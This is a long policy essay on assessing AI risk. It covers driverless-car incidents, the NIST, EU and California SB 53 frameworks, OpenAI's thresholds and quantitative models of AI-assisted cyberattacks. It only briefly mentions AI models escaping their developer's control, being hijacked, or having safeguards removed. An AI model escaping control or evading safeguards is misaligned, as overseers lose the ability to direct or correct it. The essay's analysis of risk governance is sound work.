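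Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries and were largely isolated. The incidents would not have changed its published crash rates, which cover only collisions and exclude freeways. The DMV in effect treated them as precursors, as nuclear regulators treat a valve that sticks open without doing damage. Defenders of the cars can object that people also drive into work zones, and that a ban sends passengers back to human drivers. Nobody can settle that point without comparable figures for how often human drivers and driverless cars enter work zones.

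The case for the ban is stronger because the first repair failed. The DMV said the new incidents occurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Whatever testing Waymo did on its repair did not prevent a repeat within about three months of the cars' return. Three cars entering one closure also suggests a shared fault, so the assumption that the events were independent looks doubtful. Road workers on foot have little protection, and some of them would have been hit before there was enough data for a reliable crash rate.

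The incidents also expose a weakness in operational design domains. A company can keep its cars out of a district by drawing a line on a map, but a construction closure can appear overnight, so the car itself has to recognise that it should no longer use the road.

### Cruise and the second half of a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as designed. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

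Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, because a car stopped in the road endangers others. Any developer would list hitting a pedestrian as a hazard and would plan for what the car does after a crash. But Cruise had not prepared its software for a case in which the car hit a pedestrian, misclassified the type of impact, and then pulled over with the person trapped. Cruise's crash rate would have been a poor guide to this danger, because it counts the whole sequence as one collision.

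The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but its written report to federal regulators left out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. In 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December of that year.

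Deployment in stages produces useful evidence only if the developer reports what goes wrong. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, because Waymo was the only company with usable figures for driverless miles. California has since tightened its rules. Its December 2025 proposal required companies to submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough) and to report driving-system failures monthly during driverless testing and quarterly after deployment, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The DMV approved the final rules in April 2026. The president of IIHS said in July that federal data collection was still not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

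### A boundary for general-purpose AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposes operational design domains for AI models in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model while its uses remain undefined, because it has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. In Khlaaf's view, developers should likewise assess the risks of each intended use of a model separately.

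Khlaaf describes each use under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard arises, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability), and the assets at stake. Assessors go through the combinations, list the hazards, and rate each one for severity and frequency. One example is an image classifier for skin cancer whose training images include too few patients with darker skin. The hazard is a missed cancer, which Khlaaf rates as critical and probable. Someone who tested only the classifier's average accuracy could easily overlook this hazard.

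The method suits a product like this, with known users and a single purpose, but it gets harder to apply as the number of uses grows. Khlaaf's headings contain 17 fields of application, 8 kinds of people, 6 parts of the system, 19 protected characteristics and 7 types of asset. That makes more than 100,000 combinations, even before any of these categories is subdivided. Many would be empty or trivial, and software could draft the entries, but somebody would still have to judge which hazards were real.

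A general-purpose model is also much harder to keep inside its domain. Waymo controls where its cars go, so a passenger cannot take one across a snowy mountain pass, but a chatbot's user can move from recipes to drug doses in one sentence. The developer can add a filter or train the model to refuse, but either way fallible software has to recognise the boundary, as Waymo's cars had to at the construction site. Criminals will look for ways across it, and if the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run a copy with the filter removed.

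Khlaaf could answer that this is a reason to permit only the uses somebody has assessed. That position is consistent, and regulators treat aircraft that way. But it has a large drawback, since much of the value of a general-purpose model comes from uses its developer never listed. The proposal is therefore more practical for a hospital or bank that builds a product on a model than for the company that releases the model to everyone.

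Even within a well-defined domain, somebody has to estimate how often each hazard will occur, and Khlaaf leaves that outside the paper's scope. Waymo can divide crashes by miles and compare the result with decades of police records, but few uses of a chatbot have a human benchmark as good. A developer can still widen access in stages and count serious failures per conversation. If a million trial conversations pass without one, the true rate could still be three per million by the rule of three, or 300 failures a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. The developer could correct a fault that caused small harms once reports came in, but a single failure that helped with a biological attack could be the catastrophe that the trial was supposed to prevent.

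## Official frameworks: NIST, the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

When one failure could be catastrophic, a developer has to judge the risk before release. Three official documents now shape how companies do this: a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and California's SB 53 law. None sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so companies mostly choose their own.

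### NIST's four functions

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Any organisation can apply it to any AI system, from a spam filter to a frontier model. NIST divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the system's risks, who can stop it and how staff should raise concerns.
- **Map:** describe what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
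- **Measure:** test the system, track the risks on the list and record any that nobody can measure.
- **Manage:** decide whether to go ahead, deal with the worst risks first and watch the system in use.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to its AI risk framework. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confident false answers and help with weapons. The main framework still dates from 2023, but NIST is revising it, according to a notice on its opening part, *Framing Risk* (2023). Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and mainly address narrower systems.

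NIST gives several reasons why AI risks are hard to measure. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use, and a risk that is invisible early in a system's life may grow as the system changes. Experts do not agree on reliable metrics, and people can game the ones that exist. The inner workings of many systems are opaque. The company that builds a system and the company that uses it may measure risk differently, and the builder may not share its methods. AI systems are also hard to compare with human workers because they do the same job in a different way. NIST adds that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high or low.

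The framework also sets no risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST leaves this open because the acceptable level depends heavily on the use, organisations have different priorities and resources, and norms change. It says organisations should follow any limit set by law or industry rules, and otherwise define a reasonable limit of their own. If severe harm is happening or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the risks can be managed, but it gives no figure for what counts as catastrophic.

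### A hospital chatbot

A hospital might buy a chatbot built on a general-purpose model for patients who have gone home after surgery. Patients would describe their symptoms, and the chatbot would advise them to wait, phone a nurse or go to the emergency department.

Under the "govern" function of NIST's framework, the hospital makes a senior doctor responsible for the chatbot and authorizes the nurses on duty to switch it off. The framework prompts both decisions but does not settle whether the doctor can overrule a finance director who wants to launch before winter.

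Under "map", the hospital records the system's purpose, users and setting. The system is intended for adults recovering from knee and hip operations, but some patients will ask about a partner's chest pain or whether they can double their painkillers. The hospital has to decide how many such uses to examine. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for frontier models. The hospital also knows little about how the supplier trained the model, and the supplier has little knowledge of surgical patients.

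Under "measure", the hospital writes 1,000 test cases. In 100 of them the patient has a dangerous complication, such as a blood clot, and the chatbot fails to send two of these patients for help. It also sends 90 of the 900 patients with harmless symptoms to the emergency department. If the service handles 20,000 conversations a year, of which 200 involve a dangerous complication, the same error rates would lead to about four missed complications and about 2,000 needless visits a year.

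The first number is very uncertain. Two misses in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so the yearly total could be from zero or one to 14. The hospital's telephone nurses miss four of the same 100 cases, but that difference could easily be due to chance. To tell a 2% rate from a 4% rate reliably, the hospital would need more than 1,000 dangerous cases for each group. All these figures come from tidy written cases, whereas real patients leave out symptoms and make spelling mistakes.

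In the "manage" step, someone has to decide whether to launch the chatbot. The supplier could make it more cautious, which might halve the missed clots and double the needless visits. The hospital must decide how many needless visits are worth one clot caught in time, because no step in the framework sets that number. The hospital must also decide whether to repeat the tests each time the supplier updates the model.

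Two hospitals could apply all four functions of the NIST framework to the same chatbot and get the same results, yet one could launch it while the other refused. Both would have used the framework correctly, because it lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. Different decisions are reasonable if the hospitals serve different patients or have different numbers of nurses. They are harder to defend if the only difference is how badly each hospital needs to save money, because patients bear the risk that the hospital chooses to accept.

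### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, a binding law, has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not guarantee compliance. Companies may also comply by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

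The Code's safety chapter, which the same advocacy group reproduces in full as *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

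The company must then look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include damage to mental health and the concentration of power. Its model evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. These requirements are a serious attempt to deal with incomplete lists. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so ordinary fraud that any older chatbot could assist would probably not qualify.

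For each risk, the company writes scenarios, gathers outside information, tests the model and describes how harm could occur. It estimates how likely and severe the harm is and keeps monitoring after release.

Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers need not include estimates of likelihood or damage. The company must leave a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and people may get round its safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

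The company must also justify its view that the *overall* systemic risk is acceptable. This rule is rare in official documents on AI and comes close to requiring a holistic assessment. But the Code includes no method for adding a small chance of a pandemic to a larger chance of election interference, and the company sets every limit itself.

Independent evaluators must normally help test the model. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company is exempt if it can show that the model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. It cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business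 days. This limit addresses the complaint that developers could suppress a bad result in early audits.

### "State of the art"

The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for modelling and estimating risk but does not name any, so a company cannot tell from it whether to draw fault trees, survey specialists or simulate attacks. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as whatever methods the providers of these models accept as the best. A company should therefore use better methods than those its competitors accept.

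The Code gives companies just as much freedom in how they express the result. Suppose two companies study the same risk of a cyberattack. The first reports a risk score of "moderate". The second reports a 1% to 5% chance of an attack each year and damage of €100 million to €1 billion, which implies an average loss of between €1 million and €50 million a year. The Code's examples permit both formats. A regulator could do little with "moderate", but could compare the second estimate with a limit or with next year's estimate.

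Leaving the method open is useful because the duty to use the state of the art becomes stricter, without a new law, if researchers develop a better method. A company that still writes "moderate" may then be in breach. But nobody can say with confidence what the duty requires today. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code, and says in a note that it does not believe this sample company framework is state of the art.

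### Deadlines and enforcement

The Code's main commitments set deadlines around a model's release. The company must finalise its general safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model falls under the rules, and at least two weeks before release. It must also complete a full risk assessment before release, and give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market.

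The company can send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith, but it must promptly send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The public could be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the full test results. If the company later changes the model in a way that undermines its earlier justification, it must redo the assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Even without such a change, it must send an update every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

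These deadlines apply to documents, so a company could meet them all even if it rushed its testing. As one safeguard, the report must describe the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators had. But the report doesn't need approval, so the company can start selling the model before anyone at the AI Office has read it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

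It is less certain that the Commission can check the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the Commission's AI safety unit. The Code also relies on companies to report serious incidents, within five days for a major cybersecurity breach. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of an OpenAI security incident in July from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

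### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

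The definition is much more precise than anything in NIST's framework, but it omits a great deal. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes would not reach it either. The word "foreseeable" excludes events that nobody could have thought of. The threshold of 50 deaths measures only severity, and the law has no equivalent of the aviation rule that a catastrophic failure should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours.

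SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that these developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company. This reporting is valuable because outsiders otherwise learn little about models before release. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

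Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no mechanism for verifying what companies report. It adds that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The second criticism is slightly too harsh, because the law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that has promised to withdraw a dangerous model must do so. But companies write these frameworks themselves, and can make their promises vague enough to keep easily.

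| | NIST framework | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Binding |
| Harms covered | Any harm from any AI system | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | Single incidents with over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The organisation | The company, which must justify it | The company, in its published framework |
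| Due at release | Nothing | Report to the AI Office, up to 15 business days late | Public summary of risk assessments |

### Two definitions inside OpenAI

A company that sells the same model in California and the EU has to satisfy both sets of rules, and it may also have its own policy. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, countries and US states differ over key definitions and over which models to cover.

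Since 2023, OpenAI has had a *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy for the most dangerous capabilities. On 28 May 2026 it added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The new framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, while the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* addresses "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

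In dollars, OpenAI's internal threshold for severe harm is at least 200 times as high as the threshold in the legal framework. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a water system killed 500 people and cost $20 billion. It would be far above the legal threshold and well below the internal one. Someone who asks whether OpenAI has assessed its models for catastrophic risk could therefore get two different but accurate answers, depending on which threshold is used.

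OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the company's internal policy may use different definitions of catastrophic risk. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. A footnote in the Preparedness Framework explains that OpenAI's safeguards also cover many smaller harms, and that the company set a high bar so that the worst dangers would get enough attention. A company can sensibly keep a separate process for the worst cases, so two definitions do not prove that it neglects lesser harms.

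It is unclear whether either definition affects decisions. OpenAI, like other developers, sorts models by capability, and the expected number of deaths plays no visible part in where its tiers begin. The legal framework has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons, and a model reaches the second if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. That test is almost word for word the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, even though the amount of harm that defines a catastrophe changed by a large factor.

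OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of three of the Code's four named risks. It treats one-off test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Both are sensible responses to weak tests. Its public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them for every named risk. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and considers monitoring after release a better tool than testing beforehand. OpenAI says in the framework that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it gives no number for those levels. It bases the final decision on what it calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

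### Flexible processes or fixed limits

Should governments let companies choose their own methods and limits? The fullest recent defence of flexibility is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting for evidence may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is a way out because it makes companies produce the evidence. They know most about their models, so they design the safety practices and disclose the results, and the state checks their claims. (One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for California's Office of Emergency Services.)

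The history of the one number that lawmakers did fix, a threshold for training compute, supports this argument. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. When the Code appeared in July 2025, its lead drafters said they had assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. SB 53's higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, can leave out models that pose risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it missed the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which US government tests had found much easier to hijack than their American rivals. More efficient training could also put more capable models below the threshold. California will review it every year from 2027.

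A test required by law could become just as outdated. If a 2023 law had required companies to report scores on a set of biology questions, they might still be reporting them long after every new model answered all the questions correctly.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy. The first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee argues that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk society should accept. Britain's AI Security Institute has expert testers, but it depends on companies' cooperation and cannot make a company act when the two disagree about whether a model is safe.

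California moved in this direction on the same day. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a panel of experts and state officials recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. The companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. These proposals are not yet law, but they came only about fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, and they would replace much of the trust in the "trust but verify" approach with independent testing.

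The two sides agree on more than they appear to. The Carnegie report also calls for stronger evaluation and describes SB 53 as a first step, and the Commons committee also wants regulation to become more flexible as technology changes. Much of the remaining disagreement disappears if one separates how to measure a risk from how much risk is acceptable. Developers and researchers know far more than legislators about how to test a model, and their methods will keep improving, so there is a strong case for keeping the methods flexible. But they have no special knowledge of how many deaths the public should tolerate. They also profit from an early release while other people bear much of the harm, which is a good reason not to let them set the limit.

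The best objection to a fixed limit is that nobody could tell whether a company had met it. Suppose a government limited each company's models to a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an incident with more than 50 deaths, which would come to about 1 in 1,000 a year across ten companies. If one company's specialists gave estimates ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the limit would fall inside that range, and the estimates would not show whether the company had met it. In 1979 American nuclear regulators declined to rely on the overall risk figure in the Rasmussen study for much the same reason, even though the study drew on failure rates for pumps and valves.

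A limit would still be useful in that situation if the government also decided who must prove what. If the top of the range has to be below the limit, the company fails and must add safeguards or find better evidence. If only the midpoint has to be below it, the company may pass, but outsiders can see the range and dispute it. Under the present rules, the company could report that the risk is "moderate" and acceptable. The limit would be most useful for risks where specialists can already produce a defensible range. Their most detailed attempts are for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

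## Models that put numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime is a sensible place to start putting numbers on AI risk because attacks happen every day, the harm is mostly financial, and police forces and security companies keep some record of it. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published two papers on how to do this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives it a first trial on nine kinds of attack. The aim is to turn a test score into a claim that others can check, for example that an AI model with that score will push expected damage above $1 billion a year. The method is one candidate for the "state-of-the-art" modelling that the EU's Code of Practice requires but does not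 define.

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack. The lists that the team started from allow 560 combinations, so they kept those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps that must all go right for the attacker.
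3. Estimate each part for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This baseline draws on published crime data, past cases and a specialist's review.
4. For each part, pick a relevant benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks for AI models.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that gives a range for the yearly loss.

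Reactor engineers would recognise most of these steps. The fifth is unusual because it links what an AI can do in a test to what criminals would do with the AI.

### Forty attempts a year

Take an imaginary crime with invented figures. Ten gangs each attack four firms a year, which makes 40 attempts. An attack has four steps, and each has a 0.5 chance of success once the step before it has succeeded. A completed attack costs the victim $5 million. The expected loss is:

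40 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $5 million = $12.5 million a year

Now give the gangs an AI that makes every step a little easier:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds | Successful attacks per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 2.5 | $12.5 million |
| 0.6 | 13.0% | 5.2 | $25.9 million |
| 0.7 | 24.0% | 9.6 | $48.0 million |

Raising the chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.6 more than doubles the loss, although the improvement looks modest at any single step. AI could also bring in new criminals. If five more gangs joined with the same 0.6 chance at each step, there would be 60 attempts and the loss would reach $38.9 million.

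Multiplying the four chances is valid even though the steps are connected, because each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the previous one worked. This avoids the mistake of treating two pumps in the same room as independent. The danger is that the people who estimate the figures make errors.

Suppose the experts settle on 0.6 for every step but could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel out. With two estimates too high and two too low, the true loss is $24.5 million, close to the estimated $25.9 million. All four errors would be in the same direction only one time in eight. But if the experts have misjudged how useful AI is to criminals in general, they will make the same error at every step, and the true loss is either $12.5 million or $48 million. Even a shared error of 0.05 leaves a range from $18.3 million to $35.7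 million. The problem gets worse as the chain gets longer. If ten factors are each 10% too high, their product is 2.6 times the true value.

In their simulation, Murray and colleagues draw all the values for each run from a single expert. A pessimistic expert's estimates therefore stay together, which preserves the wide range in the results. This is a good precaution, but it can't reveal an error that all the experts share.

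### Asking the experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical estimates from specialists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it for reactors. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot of the SaferAI approach, argues that the first AI risk models must rely heavily on it because there is so little data.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine scenarios, in which a gang uses ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small and medium-sized firms. The model for this scenario has ten factors, and the experts estimated each one at five levels of AI ability, so a full set is 50 estimates per person. For every estimate they gave the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence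 that the truth lay within the range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and estimated again on their own. The procedure can take up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

The discussion revealed disagreements that a single risk score would hide. Some experts thought AI would draw in many new criminals. Others replied that the main obstacles to joining a ransomware business are money and reputation, which AI does not supply. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at programming would help a gang negotiate a ransom, since many victims follow company policy when deciding whether to pay.

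The experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert gave an estimate only a third of the baseline figure, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

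Consulting nine experts on one scenario took most of the available human effort, so the team simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences, and had it give estimates as each of these people. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

The team could compare the simulated experts with the human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the humans' and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total loss was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts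 also sometimes predicted less danger from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense if it can solve all the easier ones as well.

### What the nine models suggest

The scenarios range from amateurs who divert a company's payments to an elite government unit that steals weapons designs. The ones in between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that knock a service offline, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity companies.

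With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and they rose most for amateur attackers. Losses were higher still when Murray and colleagues modelled an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks they used. This second case may be the better guide by late 2026, since models have improved a lot in a year. The main cause of the increase varied by scenario. In some it was more attackers, and in others it was a better chance of success or more damage, but it was never more attempts per attacker.

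The ranges widened as the assumed AI became more capable. For the human experts' ransomware estimates, the average, or "expected", loss was larger than at least three-quarters of the simulated losses because a minority of very high values pulled it up. A reader who saw only the average would not know how much it depended on the most alarming estimates.

Some of the findings are less well supported than they appear. For example, the large rise for amateurs depends on AI's skill at deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. Both benchmarks are collections of technical problems, so the estimates for this scenario, which came from simulated experts, rest on guesses about what success at those problems implies about deception.

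Two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, showed AI *reducing* the expected loss. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the drop comes from arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a curve whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $2 million but could range from $1 million to $21 million. The average is $5 million. To account for AI, a simulated expert raises the most likely figure to $3 million but narrows the range to between $2 million and $4 million. The average falls to $3 million, even though the estimate for a typical attack has risen. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often narrowed the range in this way.

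The link to the benchmarks is also rough. One benchmark, BountyBench, tests whether an AI can find real flaws in software. The team ranked its 47 tasks by difficulty, largely using AI judgements. The best system they knew of had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added these ranks to get 113, and credited the system with the first 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks. The experts then estimated the risk from an AI that could reliably do all 14, though the real system had a different set of abilities.

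Even the baseline is uncertain, because criminals reveal little about their work and victims often don't disclose attacks. Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad figures by sending one specialist twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately false. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but one reviewer is a very small sample. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and offers them as a starting point for criticism.

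### Two other ways to model the risk

SaferAI models one attack at a time in detail, which shows defenders which step AI helps most and therefore where to spend money. But the team assumed that attackers have the AI without any working safeguards and that defenders do not improve their defences in response, so the models are of little use for predicting how the contest between attackers and defenders will develop.

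*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson and five co-authors, includes defences in its model from the start. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. (SaferAI's team also use a Bayesian network, but a simple one that follows the steps of an attack.) The network is meant to estimate the probability that a threat has crossed a limit agreed in advance. If it has, a company might have to pause a release or submit to an audit.

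A network like this can take in new evidence. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a new model gives attackers serious help. They run an exercise in which specialists attack a practice network with the model. The exercise would succeed 80% of the time if the model does give serious help, and 20% of the time if it does not. It succeeds. The chance of serious help is now:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

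If the company had agreed to hold an audit when the figure rose above 30%, it would now have to hold one. The network can also include a shared cause, such as the attackers' general skill, as a node that influences several steps.

A Bayesian network can require estimates of a large number of probabilities. A yes-or-no fact that depends on three others needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination, and a fact that depends on ten others needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues, in the report on their workshop, add that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops. A defender reacting to an attacker, who then reacts to the defender, forms such a loop. The model can therefore include defences, but it is hard to represent how they change.

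Both methods require someone to choose a danger first. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors, is more useful for finding dangers. Assessors work through four categories: what the AI can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from the system to possible harms, and from harms back to the system features that would make them possible. They also ask what could go wrong because the AI is bad at something. For example, a model that writes insecure code for an honest company creates a risk that assessors would not find by studying SaferAI's nine attackers.

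Wisakanto and co-authors suggest estimating likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the ability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. They put the result into a broad band instead of giving an exact figure, which is reasonable when the evidence is weak. For example, if the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the result is 1 in 1,000. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37.

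Broad bands are less useful for choosing safeguards, because a measure that halves a risk may leave it in the same band. The search for hazards can also produce more than anyone has time to study. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming". A company could reasonably use this method to list hazards, SaferAI's method to study a few well-documented attacks, and a Bayesian network to decide when new evidence should trigger a response.

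### The workshop of 22 experts

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to discuss the remaining obstacles. Murray, Jackson and Wisakanto co-wrote the resulting report, so it is not an independent assessment of their methods. This makes its long list of unsolved problems more persuasive, since the co-authors had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

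To estimate how much AI adds to the danger, an assessor has to know what attackers would achieve without it. That baseline is becoming harder to observe because fewer attacks will happen without AI as criminals come to use it for routine work. Public databases of software flaws also typically do not record whether AI played a part. The remaining option is a controlled trial in which some recruits attempt a task with AI and others without. Such trials are expensive, and they cannot include elite foreign intelligence units.

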